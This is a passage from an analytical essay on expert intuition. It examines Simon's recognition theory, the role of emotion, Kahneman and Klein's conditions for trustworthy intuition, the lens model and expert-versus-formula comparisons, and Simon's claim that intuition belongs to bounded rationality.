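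This finding rests on only five beginners and eight veterans. The researchers tested everyone once, so they could not observe the market driving anyone out of the profession. Years of trading may improve the skill, or successful traders may have more time to get fit, which could make their heartbeats easier to feel. To check the second possibility, the researchers adjusted for weight, heart rate and heart rate variability. The scores still predicted profit and experience, but such adjustments are unreliable with so few people.

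In a second test, the traders judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeats. Their results were unrelated to their counting scores, their profits or their experience. If counting heartbeats measures a general ability to sense the body, the two tests should agree more closely. The traders' confidence in their counts also did not predict their accuracy.

A later review, *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, accepts that the study does not establish a cause and says that on its own the result "could as well have been a fluke". It finds the result credible because other research connects the anterior insula with both heartbeat detection, through the region's size, and the tracking of financial risk. But these two correlations do not imply that heartbeat detection and risk tracking are correlated with each other. If two variables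 each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third, the correlation between them can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

Most importantly, nobody observed a bodily feeling leading to a trade. The study suggests that bodily awareness may be associated with success in one kind of trading, but it doesn't show whether traders use that awareness to choose.

### Emotions attached to chunks

Even if feelings guide experts, a theory of intuition has to explain how a feeling comes to fit the situation. Gobet and Chassy proposed that emotional responses become attached to chunks and templates. The connection between a pattern and an emotion strengthens when they repeatedly occur together. A chess player who has suffered several attacks through the same weakened pawns will come to feel uneasy on seeing them.

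Retrieving a chunk may activate one or more emotional responses. Gobet and Chassy suppose that an "emotional processor" sets the priority among these responses, changes the player's bodily state and alters the player's thinking. Unease, for example, draws attention to a danger and makes some moves more attractive than others. With more experience, the responses become better tuned, and the player may acquire responses to whole combinations of chunks. Players who have learned similar patterns may still react differently, because they vary in temperament and in their experiences while learning.

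This would explain both Simon's interruptions and Damasio's markers with a single store of patterns. It would also explain why an expert's unease might be informative when a beginner's is not, since the beginner has no patterns to attach it to. But the proposal is speculative. Gobet and Chassy added it to template theory, and the computer program that reproduces players' memory and eye movements does not include emotion. The program's success therefore doesn't support this part of the theory, and it shows that much of expert perception can be explained without emotion.

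Other researchers include feeling in their definition of intuition. Erik Dane and Michael Pratt, in *Exploring Intuition and Its Role in Managerial Decision Making* (2007), define intuitions as "affectively charged judgments that arise through rapid, nonconscious, and holistic associations". "Affect" covers mild feelings, such as feeling sure that an answer is right, as well as full emotions. Hodgkinson and colleagues, who adopt much the same definition, describe the affective charge as an outcome of the intuitive process and distinguish it from emotion proper.

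The definition fits a captain with a sense of dread better than Simon's cook, who names a baking time and may feel nothing. If every intuition has an affective charge by definition, researchers cannot discover that some experts have intuitions without feeling anything. If the charge comes after the judgment, it cannot have helped to produce that judgment. Simon's definition avoids both problems because it does not mention feeling.

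### Whether emotion helps a limited mind

The psychologist Yaniv Hanoch argued in 2002 that emotion aids bounded rationality. People cannot consider everything, and emotion helps them by limiting the options and information they attend to, ranking their goals and ending a search. Economists have usually treated emotions as obstacles to optimal decisions, or as costs and benefits, as when someone crosses the street to avoid feeling guilty about a beggar. Avsar makes a case similar to Hanoch's in *Herbert Simon Meets Social Neuroscience*, objecting that the economists' approach ignores what emotions evolved to do.

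Simon's 1967 paper partly anticipated this. He called two of his ways of ending work on a goal "impatience" and "discouragement". But he defined impatience by the time spent and discouragement by the methods that had failed, so a machine with a clock and a list of failed methods could have both. Hanoch's claim also requires that the feeling stop the search at a better point than a simple rule would.

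The economist Bruce Kaufman argued in 1999 that emotional arousal is a source of bounded rationality. On this view, people think poorly when they are too bored or too agitated to concentrate, so their emotional state limits their rationality, as do their memory and computing power. For example, a fire commander who remembers past fires well may be unable to use that memory in a panic.

Hanoch and Kaufman can both be right, because the same narrowing of attention can help or harm. Easterbrook's *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* reviewed experiments on animals and people and argued that arousal reduces the range of cues they use, concentrating attention on those most central to the task. If a firefighter needs to watch only the flames ahead, some arousal will help him by shutting out distractions. But if the important cue is a soft patch of floor behind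 him, the same arousal may kill him by making him miss it. Experts may have an advantage if practice has taught them which cues are central, but not when the decisive cue is usually irrelevant.

It also matters where the emotion comes from. Fear of a weakened pawn formation may carry information about the game, whereas fear of losing one's job does not. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* found that disgust unrelated to the decks interfered with choices in the Iowa task. Harm is harder to establish outside the laboratory. W. P. Carey School of Business' *How anxiety affects CEO decision making* (2016) reports, from interviews with 84 chief executives and other leaders, that the more anxious ones took fewer strategic risks. Their companies may have missed opportunities or avoided bad ventures as a result, and the number of risks taken doesn't show which.

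Lakomski thinks Simon gave emotion far too small a role. In the work on administration that she quotes, he treated a correct decision as one that achieves given values, and left the choice of values to policy. He later explained intelligence as the manipulation of symbols, at a level where the workings of the brain hardly matter. She also cites a list of problems this approach has not solved, including how to integrate "emotion, feeling and affect". In her view, neuroscience has shown that people cannot reason or decide without emotion, so theories like Simon's need substantial revision.

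Part of this criticism is right. Simon explained how emotion selects a problem but said little about how it might favour one solution, and Gobet and Chassy complain that he never spelled out the links between emotion and intuition. But his 1967 paper made emotion a necessary part of any mind that has many needs and can attend to few of them. Simon's long-time collaborator Allen Newell and two other researchers wrote the list of unsolved problems, so it is weak evidence of what Simon himself had overlooked.

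Lakomski's stronger conclusion, that reasoning is impossible without emotion, also goes beyond her evidence. Damasio's patients could reason well enough to pass intelligence tests, and some understood the card game while playing it badly. This suggests that people may need emotion to act on what they know, at least in some kinds of choice. Lakomski accepts that bodily states do not accompany every decision and matter more as outcomes become less certain. She advises managers to treat a gut feeling as an early warning to reconsider, rather than simply trust it. Simon gave emotion a similar role in 1967.

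## When recognition can be trusted

A gut feeling that warns someone to reconsider, or a move or diagnosis that comes to mind at once, is useful only if it is right reasonably often. Simon's account of intuition doesn't explain when it will be, because a cue can call up a wrong answer as well as a right one. For example, a club player who has learned a bad reply to an opening may recognise the position as quickly as a master.

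Kahneman and Klein derived two conditions from Simon's account of intuition as recognition. The environment must provide valid cues to the right answer, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. If either condition fails, a correct intuition is just luck.

### Whether there is anything to recognise

Environmental validity is how reliably the available cues predict the outcomes that matter. Experts need not be able to name these cues. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building gives early signs that it will soon collapse. But if traders could predict a share's price from public information, they would already have acted on it and the price would have changed. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust an experienced commander's intuition about a building more than a trader's about a share. The argument applies less clearly to the London traders who counted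 their heartbeats, because prices may not perfectly reflect information over the short periods these traders held their futures.

An environment can be valid and still uncertain. A poker player who wins 55% of even-money bets loses 45 in every hundred but ends up ten bets ahead. Skill in such a game means finding favourable bets, so one bad result is little evidence that the player lacks skill.

It is often hard to know in advance whether valid cues exist. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, though Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call political experts marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. To illustrate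 this, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

They may well be right about long-term forecasts, but the experts' failure does not prove it. The experts could also have failed because they had learned the wrong cues or rarely found out why a forecast had gone wrong. If we call an environment unpredictable whenever experts do badly in it, we can never find an exception to the theory. A fair test has to measure predictability separately from the experts' success.

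### What people learn from feedback

Valid cues are of little use if people cannot learn which cues are valid. Larrick and Feiler contrast weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether it rained, with clinical psychologists, who may never know for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is quick and clear, and "wicked" if feedback is likely to mislead.

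Hogarth describes a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues, but did not wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and his predictions came true. A researcher who scored only his accuracy would have thought him an excellent diagnostician. To discover the mistake, someone would have had to test his predictions on patients he had not touched.

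Missing feedback can mislead people too. Managers see how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they reject would have performed. Suppose a manager hires only graduates of famous universities, and 70% of them succeed. The policy looks good, but if 70% of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded, the university's name is worthless as a cue, and the manager will never find out. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells out knows that demand was higher than the stock, but not by how much. Larrick, Feiler and a colleague found that people in this position underestimate demand, even when they have relevant training and a financial reason to be accurate.

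Good feedback on outcomes may still not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from studies covering 259 judgment tasks. When people could practise, the correlation between their judgments and the truth rose by an average of 0.18 over about a hundred trials. But there was no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their performance. Telling them how the cues related to the outcome did help them use the cues better.

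A hundred trials are few compared with a career, so experts may still learn from outcomes. But the result suggests that people can learn much faster if somebody tells them what to look for. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students study what doctors have learned from thousands of earlier patients before they treat any of their own. The training programme based on the neonatal nurses' cues did something similar for new nurses. An opportunity to learn can therefore include other people's experience, though a student may still need practice to recognise the cues in a real infant.

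### Experts in part of a job

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had studied experts in fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report his lists of occupations. He found evidence of skill in eleven, including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Experienced people did poorly in seven: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

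Shanteau found that skill tended to go with predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, which fits the two conditions. He also thought it helped if the thing being judged did not change, but this can hardly be essential, since test pilots are skilled even though their aircraft change constantly. Shanteau looked for these features after he knew which occupations did well, so his lists are more useful as a source of the theory than as a test of it.

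Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning skill in some parts of a job but not others, and think most professionals have it. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail.

Financial analysts can move from a task they are good at to one they are bad at without noticing. Larrick and Feiler explain that analysts can estimate what a share should cost now, largely from the company's earnings and what investors are paying for the earnings of other companies. Price changes are close to random, so years of experience do not help analysts predict them. But both tasks involve the same companies and much the same information, so an analyst who is good at valuing shares may easily feel qualified to predict how their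 prices will change.

### A formula for accuracy

Psychologists can separate the limits of an environment from the limits of the person judging it by using the lens model, which is based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Suppose a doctor sees the temperature, pulse and age of many patients and estimates how ill each will become. A researcher calculates the weighted sum of these cues that best predicts how ill the patients actually became, and another weighted sum that best predicts the doctor's estimates. The lens model equation then gives the doctor's accuracy:

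accuracy = G × Re × Rs + residual

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the outcomes. It is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.
- **G**, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the doctor gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- **Re** is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
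- **Rs** is the doctor's consistency, the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the weighted sum that best predicts those.

The residual is C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²), where C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the doctor correctly uses a patient's colour, which the researcher did not record. It is zero in the following examples.

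A skilled judge with G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77 in a predictable environment, where Re = 0.9. In an unpredictable one, where Re = 0.4, the same skill gives an accuracy of only 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.34, because even the best possible weights would give only 0.4.

The equation also explains how a statistical model of a judge can beat the judge. The model applies the judge's own weights without lapses from fatigue or distraction, so Rs = 1. Accuracy then rises from 0.77 to 0.86 in the predictable environment and from 0.34 to 0.38 in the unpredictable one. Both increases are 11%, so low predictability does not by itself give the model a bigger relative advantage. But people may be less consistent when cues are unreliable. If Rs fell to 0.6 in the unpredictable environment, the judge's accuracy would be 0.23, while the model's would still be 0.38.

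Across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, the average scores were 0.81 for how well people weighted the cues (G), 0.79 for the predictability of the environment (Re) and 0.80 for people's consistency (Rs). People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of models of their judgments was 0.64. G was unrelated to Re, so people generally weighted the cues about as well in unpredictable environments as in predictable ones. In studies of real-world judgments, however, people were more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

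In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), the accuracy of weather forecasts varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate the forecasts would be. This supports the condition about valid cues better than Tetlock's results do, because the researchers did not infer predictability from the forecasters' success.

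The lens model is less suited to measuring the kind of recognition found in chess, because a weighted sum of separate cues misses combinations, such as how a bishop's value depends on where the pawns stand. A master who always judges the same position the same way could therefore have a low Rs. Some of the master's skill would be in the residual, and would be lost if a weighted sum replaced the master. The residual correlation C averaged 0.17 in the tasks Karelaia and Hogarth classified as involving experts, compared with 0.03 for novices, so experts may have been using combinations of cues, or cues the researchers had not measured. However, once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, including C, experts were more consistent than novices but not reliably more accurate.

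### Experts against statistical rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts made by simple statistical rules. The predicted outcomes ranged from success at university to violence. The rules were more accurate in almost every study, although the clinicians had all the information the rules used and often more.

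Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data collected by Meehl to test whether models of clinicians could be more accurate than the clinicians themselves. In the data, 29 clinical psychologists had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg calculated the weights that best reproduced each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians' average accuracy was 0.28 and their models' was 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinician they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

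Kahneman and Klein take this as evidence that inconsistency substantially reduces the accuracy of human judgment. But in Goldberg's data, removing inconsistency raised accuracy by only 0.03. A simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached an accuracy of 0.44. The average clinician had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46 and an Rs of 0.77, so wrong weights reduced accuracy more than inconsistency did. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave an accuracy of 0.35, also better than the typical model. A hospital that wanted better judgments without checking them against outcomes would therefore have gained more by averaging clinicians' ratings than by modelling one clinician, though averaging would have taken much more of the clinicians' time.

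The clinicians had expected the patterns in the scores to matter more than their sum, as one would expect if they were relying on recognition. Their use of patterns, or of anything else a weighted sum leaves out, helped slightly, with an average C of 0.08, but not enough to make up for the wrong weights.

A much larger review from 2000, by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Rules did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people do worse than rules when cues are weak, because statistics can detect a weak cue and a rule applies it every time. They know of no clear case in this research where a rule picked up a strong cue that clinicians had missed. Rules also do better when an environment is so predictable that only a lapse of attention can cause a mistake, as with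 automatic trains at airports.

Experts do about as well as statistical rules in some fields between these extremes. The weather forecasters in the 1997 study did about as well as a statistical formula and better than the forecasting model then in use. But these comparisons are old, and most of the rules in them were very simple. Computers have become much better at prediction since 2000 without any matching improvement in human memory, so a new count would probably favour the rules more strongly.

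Some comparisons may also put experts at a disadvantage by giving them a list of cues instead of a case to look at. In an experiment described by Larrick and Feiler, trainee doctors diagnosed skin diseases better if they read a list of the visible features before seeing a photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph in their own way. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, people facing more than three cues had an average accuracy of 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. The tasks differed in other ways too, but part of an expert's skill may well be seeing the cues.

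A rule also needs a good list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. Banks have all four for personal loans. Kahneman and Klein say that replacing loan officers' judgment with formulas has made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. The lieutenant at the overpass had none of the four, so the success of loan formulas is no reason to think he should have used one.

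### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Recognition can mislead even experts who have learned valid cues. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) begins with a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out 100 units of water using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice. After solving several problems this way, people kept trying the same method on problems that had a much simpler solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

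Chess players do the same with patterns they have known for years. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* recounts an experiment in which strong players looked for the quickest checkmate in a position. The position allowed a "smothered mate", a famous sequence in which a knight checkmates a king blocked in by its own pieces. Once players noticed this familiar mate, they failed to see a quicker one. They did find the quicker mate when the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, so they had the skill to find it, but the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it.

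Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, found that when a familiar but inferior solution was available, chess players did about as well as players three standard deviations below them normally would. If a standard deviation is 200 rating points, this is like a candidate master playing at the level of an average club player. The strongest players were less affected, so greater expertise seems to give some protection.

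Eye movements help to explain the effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, found that players' first idea drew their attention to information that fitted it and away from information that did not, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. This is what one would expect if stored patterns can trigger eye movements as well as moves, and it shows how the knowledge a master normally relies on to direct attention can also keep it in the wrong place.

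These results are less bad for experts than they sound, because in an ordinary game a slower forced mate wins just as surely as a quick one. Stopping at the first good solution was a mistake here only because the instructions asked for the fastest mate. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tested positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts avoided it, and so did most of the novices. Fixation therefore seems more likely to make an expert miss a better solution than to cause a disaster, at least when the expert can check the familiar solution by looking ahead.

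The danger is greater when an unfamiliar case looks familiar. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. A commander may see nothing that distinguishes this fire from other high-rise fires, and so expect the building to stand as long as the others did. Mentally rehearsing the plan will not help much if the commander imagines a building with its shielding intact.

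Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem with a new allergy medicine. People who already knew a lot about such medicines learned less about it than people who knew little, apparently because they assumed there was nothing new to learn. When something indicated that the product was new, they paid attention and learned more than the others. Experts can often adapt to a new situation if they realise it is new. Klein stresses that good doctors can tell when a case fits no category they know, but they can do so only if some visible feature doesn't fit.

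### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching their field tests and interviewing them, he felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates. He later called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

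Simon's account helps explain how this can happen. An answer comes to mind without any indication of where it came from. It may rest on thousands of similar cases, or on a general shortcut that requires no experience, such as judging whether someone will make a good officer by whether he looks like one.

People also tend to feel more confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is poor. An employer may hear the same praise from three referees and feel almost certain about an applicant. If all three are repeating what one former manager told them, the employer has only one piece of evidence.

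Experts can be overconfident too. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. In one study, information technology specialists and students estimated figures about the industry and, for each one, gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The specialists' estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

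Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are exceptions. When American forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained on about 90% of those occasions, and experienced bridge players judge their chances very accurately. Both groups estimate probabilities constantly and soon find out what happened. Knowing how far to trust oneself seems to be a skill that people can learn with the right feedback. But someone who is good at a task may never have had feedback on their confidence, so it is safer to ask how predictable the task is and how the person learned it than to rely on their confidence.

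This also limits how much an expert should be reassured by feeling no unease. Kahneman and Klein think that experts can be good at noticing when a situation does not fit a known pattern, but that people are bad at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. A fire captain who feels uneasy may have noticed something important, but if he feels fine, there may be nothing to notice or he may never have learned what to look for.

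### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein subtitled their article "A Failure to Disagree" and found that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, while Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures that failed. When professionals resisted a new formula, Kahneman tended to see their resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tended to see it as a reason to doubt the formula.

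They also had different experts in mind. Klein thought of people such as firefighters, who do the same job throughout their careers but sometimes meet a strange case. He found them fairly aware of their limits, perhaps because their mistakes can hurt them. Kahneman thought of people who apply their knowledge to a new purpose, such as an analyst who understands a company and then predicts its share price. Such people often get good feedback on short-term judgments but little on long-term ones, so their confidence in the first can easily spread to the second. Klein and Kahneman also had different hunches about how often professionals have intuitions without the skill to back them up. Studies of firefighters or analysts cannot settle this, because each covers only the kind of work its researchers chose.

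Researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best people in their field, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best use of the available information. A clinician who beats every novice can easily pass the first test but fail the second by doing worse than a formula. A patient choosing between two doctors needs the first comparison, but a hospital that could use the formula needs both.

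They agreed on some practical methods, including Klein's "premortem". Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has already failed disastrously. Each member spends two minutes writing down why, and then they read out their reasons, starting with the leader. This gives people permission to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves, but it works only if someone on the team knows enough to think of the right reason.

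## Simon's argument that intuition belongs to bounded rationality

Simon thought expert intuition was one of the procedures that the behavioural theory of rationality describes, so the theory doesn't need to be extended to include it. This is a stronger claim than that expert intuition can be trusted under certain conditions. A response can be dependable without being a rational choice, as when people blink at something flying towards their eyes.

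### The steps of the argument

Simon argued for this in *Reason in Human Affairs*, in a 1987 article for managers called "Making Management Decisions", and in a 1990 survey of psychology. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. People have limited attention, memory and computing power, so in complex situations they need procedures that save computation.
2. A large memory with a good index saves computation, because a familiar cue gives direct access to what the person knows.
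3. Expert intuition is the use of such a memory.
4. The behavioural theory describes the computation-saving procedures by which people with limited minds pursue their goals.
5. Expert intuition is therefore one of the procedures that the behavioural theory describes.

Simon came to the first premise as a student in 1935, as he recalls in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987). He was studying how Milwaukee divided its recreation money between the unit that maintained the playgrounds and the unit that ran activities on them. His economics course had taught him that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. He saw no sign that anyone thought this way, or how they could, since nobody knew how to weigh better activity leaders against better-kept playgrounds. Instead, people wanted more money for the job they were responsible for. This gave them a question they could answer,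 but it did not explain how their superiors settled the dispute.

The clearest statement of the second premise is in Simon's (1990) *Invariants of Human Behavior*. In a passage that Fiori (2011) quotes in *Forms of Bounded Rationality*, Simon says that one of the main ways to act intelligently despite such limits is to store knowledge, including rules of thumb for searching, in a "richly indexed" memory. The index matters as much as the amount stored. If a chess player knows 65,536 patterns, finding the right one by checking them one by one would take about 33,000 comparisons on average. If each yes-or-no test rules out half the remaining patterns, 16 tests are enough.

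The third premise is Simon's theory of recognition, which has good experimental support in chess and weaker support on the fireground.

The fourth premise needs more care. Tossing a coin saves even more computation than recognition does, and a person can toss a coin in pursuit of a goal. If saving effort were enough, the behavioural theory would have to include every low-effort way of choosing. The argument shows fairly directly that the theory can explain expert intuition, but showing that an intuitive choice is rational also requires explaining what makes a shortcut a good one for the person who takes it.

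### Barnard's executives and Mintzberg's managers

Simon argued against people who considered intuition a separate power of the mind. One of them was Chester Barnard, a telephone company president whose book *The Functions of the Executive* came out in 1938. In the interview *L'influence de Chester Barnard*, Simon recalls reading the book soon after publication and being attracted by the central place it gave to decision-making.

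Barnard distinguished logical processes, the conscious reasoning that people can put into words or symbols, from non-logical ones, which are evident only in a judgment, decision or action. He thought executives relied heavily on non-logical processes because they seldom had time for orderly analysis. Novicevic, Hench and Wren (2002), in *“Playing by ear” . . . “in an incessant din of reasons”*, trace this view to the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, the philosopher John Dewey and Gestalt psychology, which emphasised the perception of wholes. They also think Barnard anticipated, by nearly two decades, most of what Michael Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully state.

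Barnard's and Simon's views were more alike than their terms suggest. Barnard thought non-logical processes came partly from what people absorb without effort from their bodies and surroundings, and partly from the mass of facts, patterns and techniques they acquire by study and experience. The second source is very like Simon's indexed memory. Simon added an account of how a person gets from the stored pattern to the decision, which Barnard had left largely unexplained.

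The management scholar Henry Mintzberg separated analysis from intuition more sharply. After reading about research on the two halves of the brain, he proposed in 1976 that planning relies on the left hemisphere, which handles logic and step-by-step thinking, and managing on the right, which handles intuition and synthesis. He wrote that good managers "revel in ambiguity". Mintzberg dates his doubts about Simon's view to his 1977 review of Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*. The two exchanged letters about intuition, and Mintzberg later published part of the correspondence in *Analysis and Intuition in Management* (1989).

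In his 1987 article, Simon answers the argument from the brain by pointing out that research had shown some division of labour between the hemispheres, but not that either could solve problems or make decisions without the other. This is a good answer to the anatomical argument, but intuition and analysis could be different processes even if both used the whole brain, and Mintzberg's point about synthesis doesn't depend on anatomy. A manager who forms a new idea of what a company should become seems to be doing more than retrieving an old one.

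Simon held that the "insight" people consider necessary for discovery is just recognition, and he offered one of his own discoveries as an example. In a typical book, about half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth occur twice and a twelfth three times. Simon had probably known of such regularities since the 1930s, and in 1954 he found an explanation. He noticed that the fractions fit the formula 1/[i(i + 1)], where i is the number of times a word occurs, and that one can write this as a ratio of factorials. He vaguely remembered seeing similar ratios in a table of integrals, searched the table, and found a function that suggested a model based on probability.

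The result was new, although familiar patterns supplied several of the steps towards it. But Simon also searched, and he admits that his memory of the episode is sketchy. An anecdote from the theory's own author is weak evidence that all insight works this way, but it does show that a new idea can come from old patterns, which Mintzberg's contrast makes easy to overlook.

Simon sometimes went further and said that intuition applies the same logic as analysis, only subconsciously. Many management researchers now reject this and treat intuition as a distinct process that takes in a great deal of information at once. They may be right, but the argument above does not depend on Simon's stronger claim. Recognition can work quite differently from analysis and still be a sensible procedure for a limited mind.

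### Whether the choice has to be conscious

Simon's own definitions create a more awkward difficulty for his argument. Fiori collects passages in which Simon ties bounded rationality to intention. In 1957 Simon wrote that someone who intends to be rational has to build a simplified model of the real situation. In 1972 he and Newell said that when they watched people solve problems they were observing "intendedly rational behavior". James March, who worked closely with Simon, called intended rationality the core of the idea. Fiori takes Simon to mean deliberate, conscious thought. If so, an intuition that comes without such thought is by definition not boundedly rational, and Simon's argument works only because the meaning of "bounded rationality" has changed.

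Fiori thinks Simon came to treat conscious problem-solving and unconscious intuition as the two extremes of rational behaviour, both produced by the same information-processing mechanism. Simon's emphasis did change, but Fiori notes that March and Simon had already described routine responses in 1958. In their account, organisations repeat what they did before unless a situation is unexpected, in which case they start solving problems.

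Simon's theory also gives a reason not to make consciousness a requirement for bounded rationality. He applied the concept to computers as well as to people, because both process symbols with limited capacity. He explained how a chess program selects a move without mentioning awareness, so it would be odd to require awareness when a person selects the same move by a similar process.

Intention is harder to give up, because a choice can only be rational relative to a goal. Here Simon can appeal to productions, the stored pairs of a condition and an action. In his 1992 paper he calls them descendants of the behaviourists' links between stimulus and response, but not identical with them. One important difference is that a production can include the person's current goal among its conditions, whereas a blink happens whatever the person is trying to do. A fire commander who sees an open stairwell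 door may think of closing it if the goal is to contain the fire, or of sending a crew up the stairs if the goal is to get people out.

Saying that an unconscious response serves an intention can mean that the response would be different if the goal were different. Researchers could test this by changing the goal while keeping the cues the same. For example, a chess player who needs only a draw should think of different moves from one who has to win in the same position.

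But this reply shows only that a production can include a goal among its conditions, not that most people's productions do. Someone who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and drives to the office instead has evidently followed a habit that took no account of the goal. The players who missed the quickest checkmate because they saw a familiar one responded in a way that fitted the goal of giving checkmate, but not the goal of doing so as fast as possible. The active goal may also differ from the one a person professes. And a goal among the conditions explains only why the response serves that goal, not whether the person chose the goal or would defend it on reflection.

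### Choosing without comparing options

The commanders Klein interviewed usually acted on the first option they thought of. Simon's house seller, by contrast, had a price in mind and checked each offer against it. A commander who recognises a fire and orders the usual attack at once seems neither to search nor to apply a standard of "good enough", so it is fair to ask how much of Simon's theory applies to such decisions.

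Satisficing requires only an option and a standard to judge it by, and the lieutenant at the overpass had both. Newell and Simon described problem-solving as a generator that proposes solutions and a test that accepts or rejects them. The lieutenant generated solutions from memory and tested them in his imagination.

This answer doesn't apply to the commander who acts immediately, because he has skipped the test. One could say that he searched his memory, since Simon suggested regarding a well-stocked memory as part of the environment to which a mind adapts. On that view, looking something up in memory is a bit like looking around a room. But if all remembering is search, we can't use the word to distinguish the grandmaster who calculates for ten minutes from the one who moves at once.

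It is better to accept that the commander neither searched nor satisficed, and to deny that bounded rationality consists of these two procedures. By Simon's own account, he arrived at satisficing and heuristic search about twenty years after bounded rationality. Fiori describes satisficing as a "weak method", which people use when a problem is unfamiliar or poorly structured. In the 1990 paper, experts likewise turn to selective search when recognition is not enough. The theory therefore predicts a lack of search in familiar situations. It would count against the theory if experts searched just as much in familiar situations as in unfamiliar ones, but the chess studies and the fire at the pumping station suggest that they don't.

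### Patterns that nobody ever analysed

In his best-known line on the subject, from the 1987 article, Simon calls intuition and good judgment "analyses frozen into habit and into the capacity for rapid response through recognition". The idea is appealing because it suggests that an intuition is rational if the reasoning that first produced it was. For example, a chess player who once worked out why a sacrifice succeeds can later see it without repeating the analysis.

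A study that Simon cites fits this. R. Bhaskar asked business students and experienced businesspeople to think aloud about a company's problems. The two groups' final analyses were much alike, but the experienced group spotted the key features quickly, while the students reached them by slow, explicit reasoning. Still, the similar analyses do not show that the experienced group had once gone through the students' steps.

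The line is wrong as a general claim. Simon compared intuition to recognising a friend, and nobody learns a friend's face by analysing it. The neonatal nurses could not at first name their cues, so the cues probably did not all begin as explicit reasoning. The program CHREST acquires its chess patterns by looking at positions. Simon himself gives a counterexample in a 1986 passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *Herbert Simon*. He says that a streetwise resident of a slum has good intuition about situations that often arise there, and that this skill has the same basis as a manager's. The resident may have reasoned about some of these situations, but surely picked up much of the skill by living through them.

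Simon's argument survives without the claim that intuitions come from earlier analysis, because its third premise requires only that experts use an indexed memory, not that they filled it by analysis. But if earlier reasoning does not make an intuition rational, something else has to. The obvious candidate is correction by experience, as when a resident who misjudges a stranger soon discovers the mistake.

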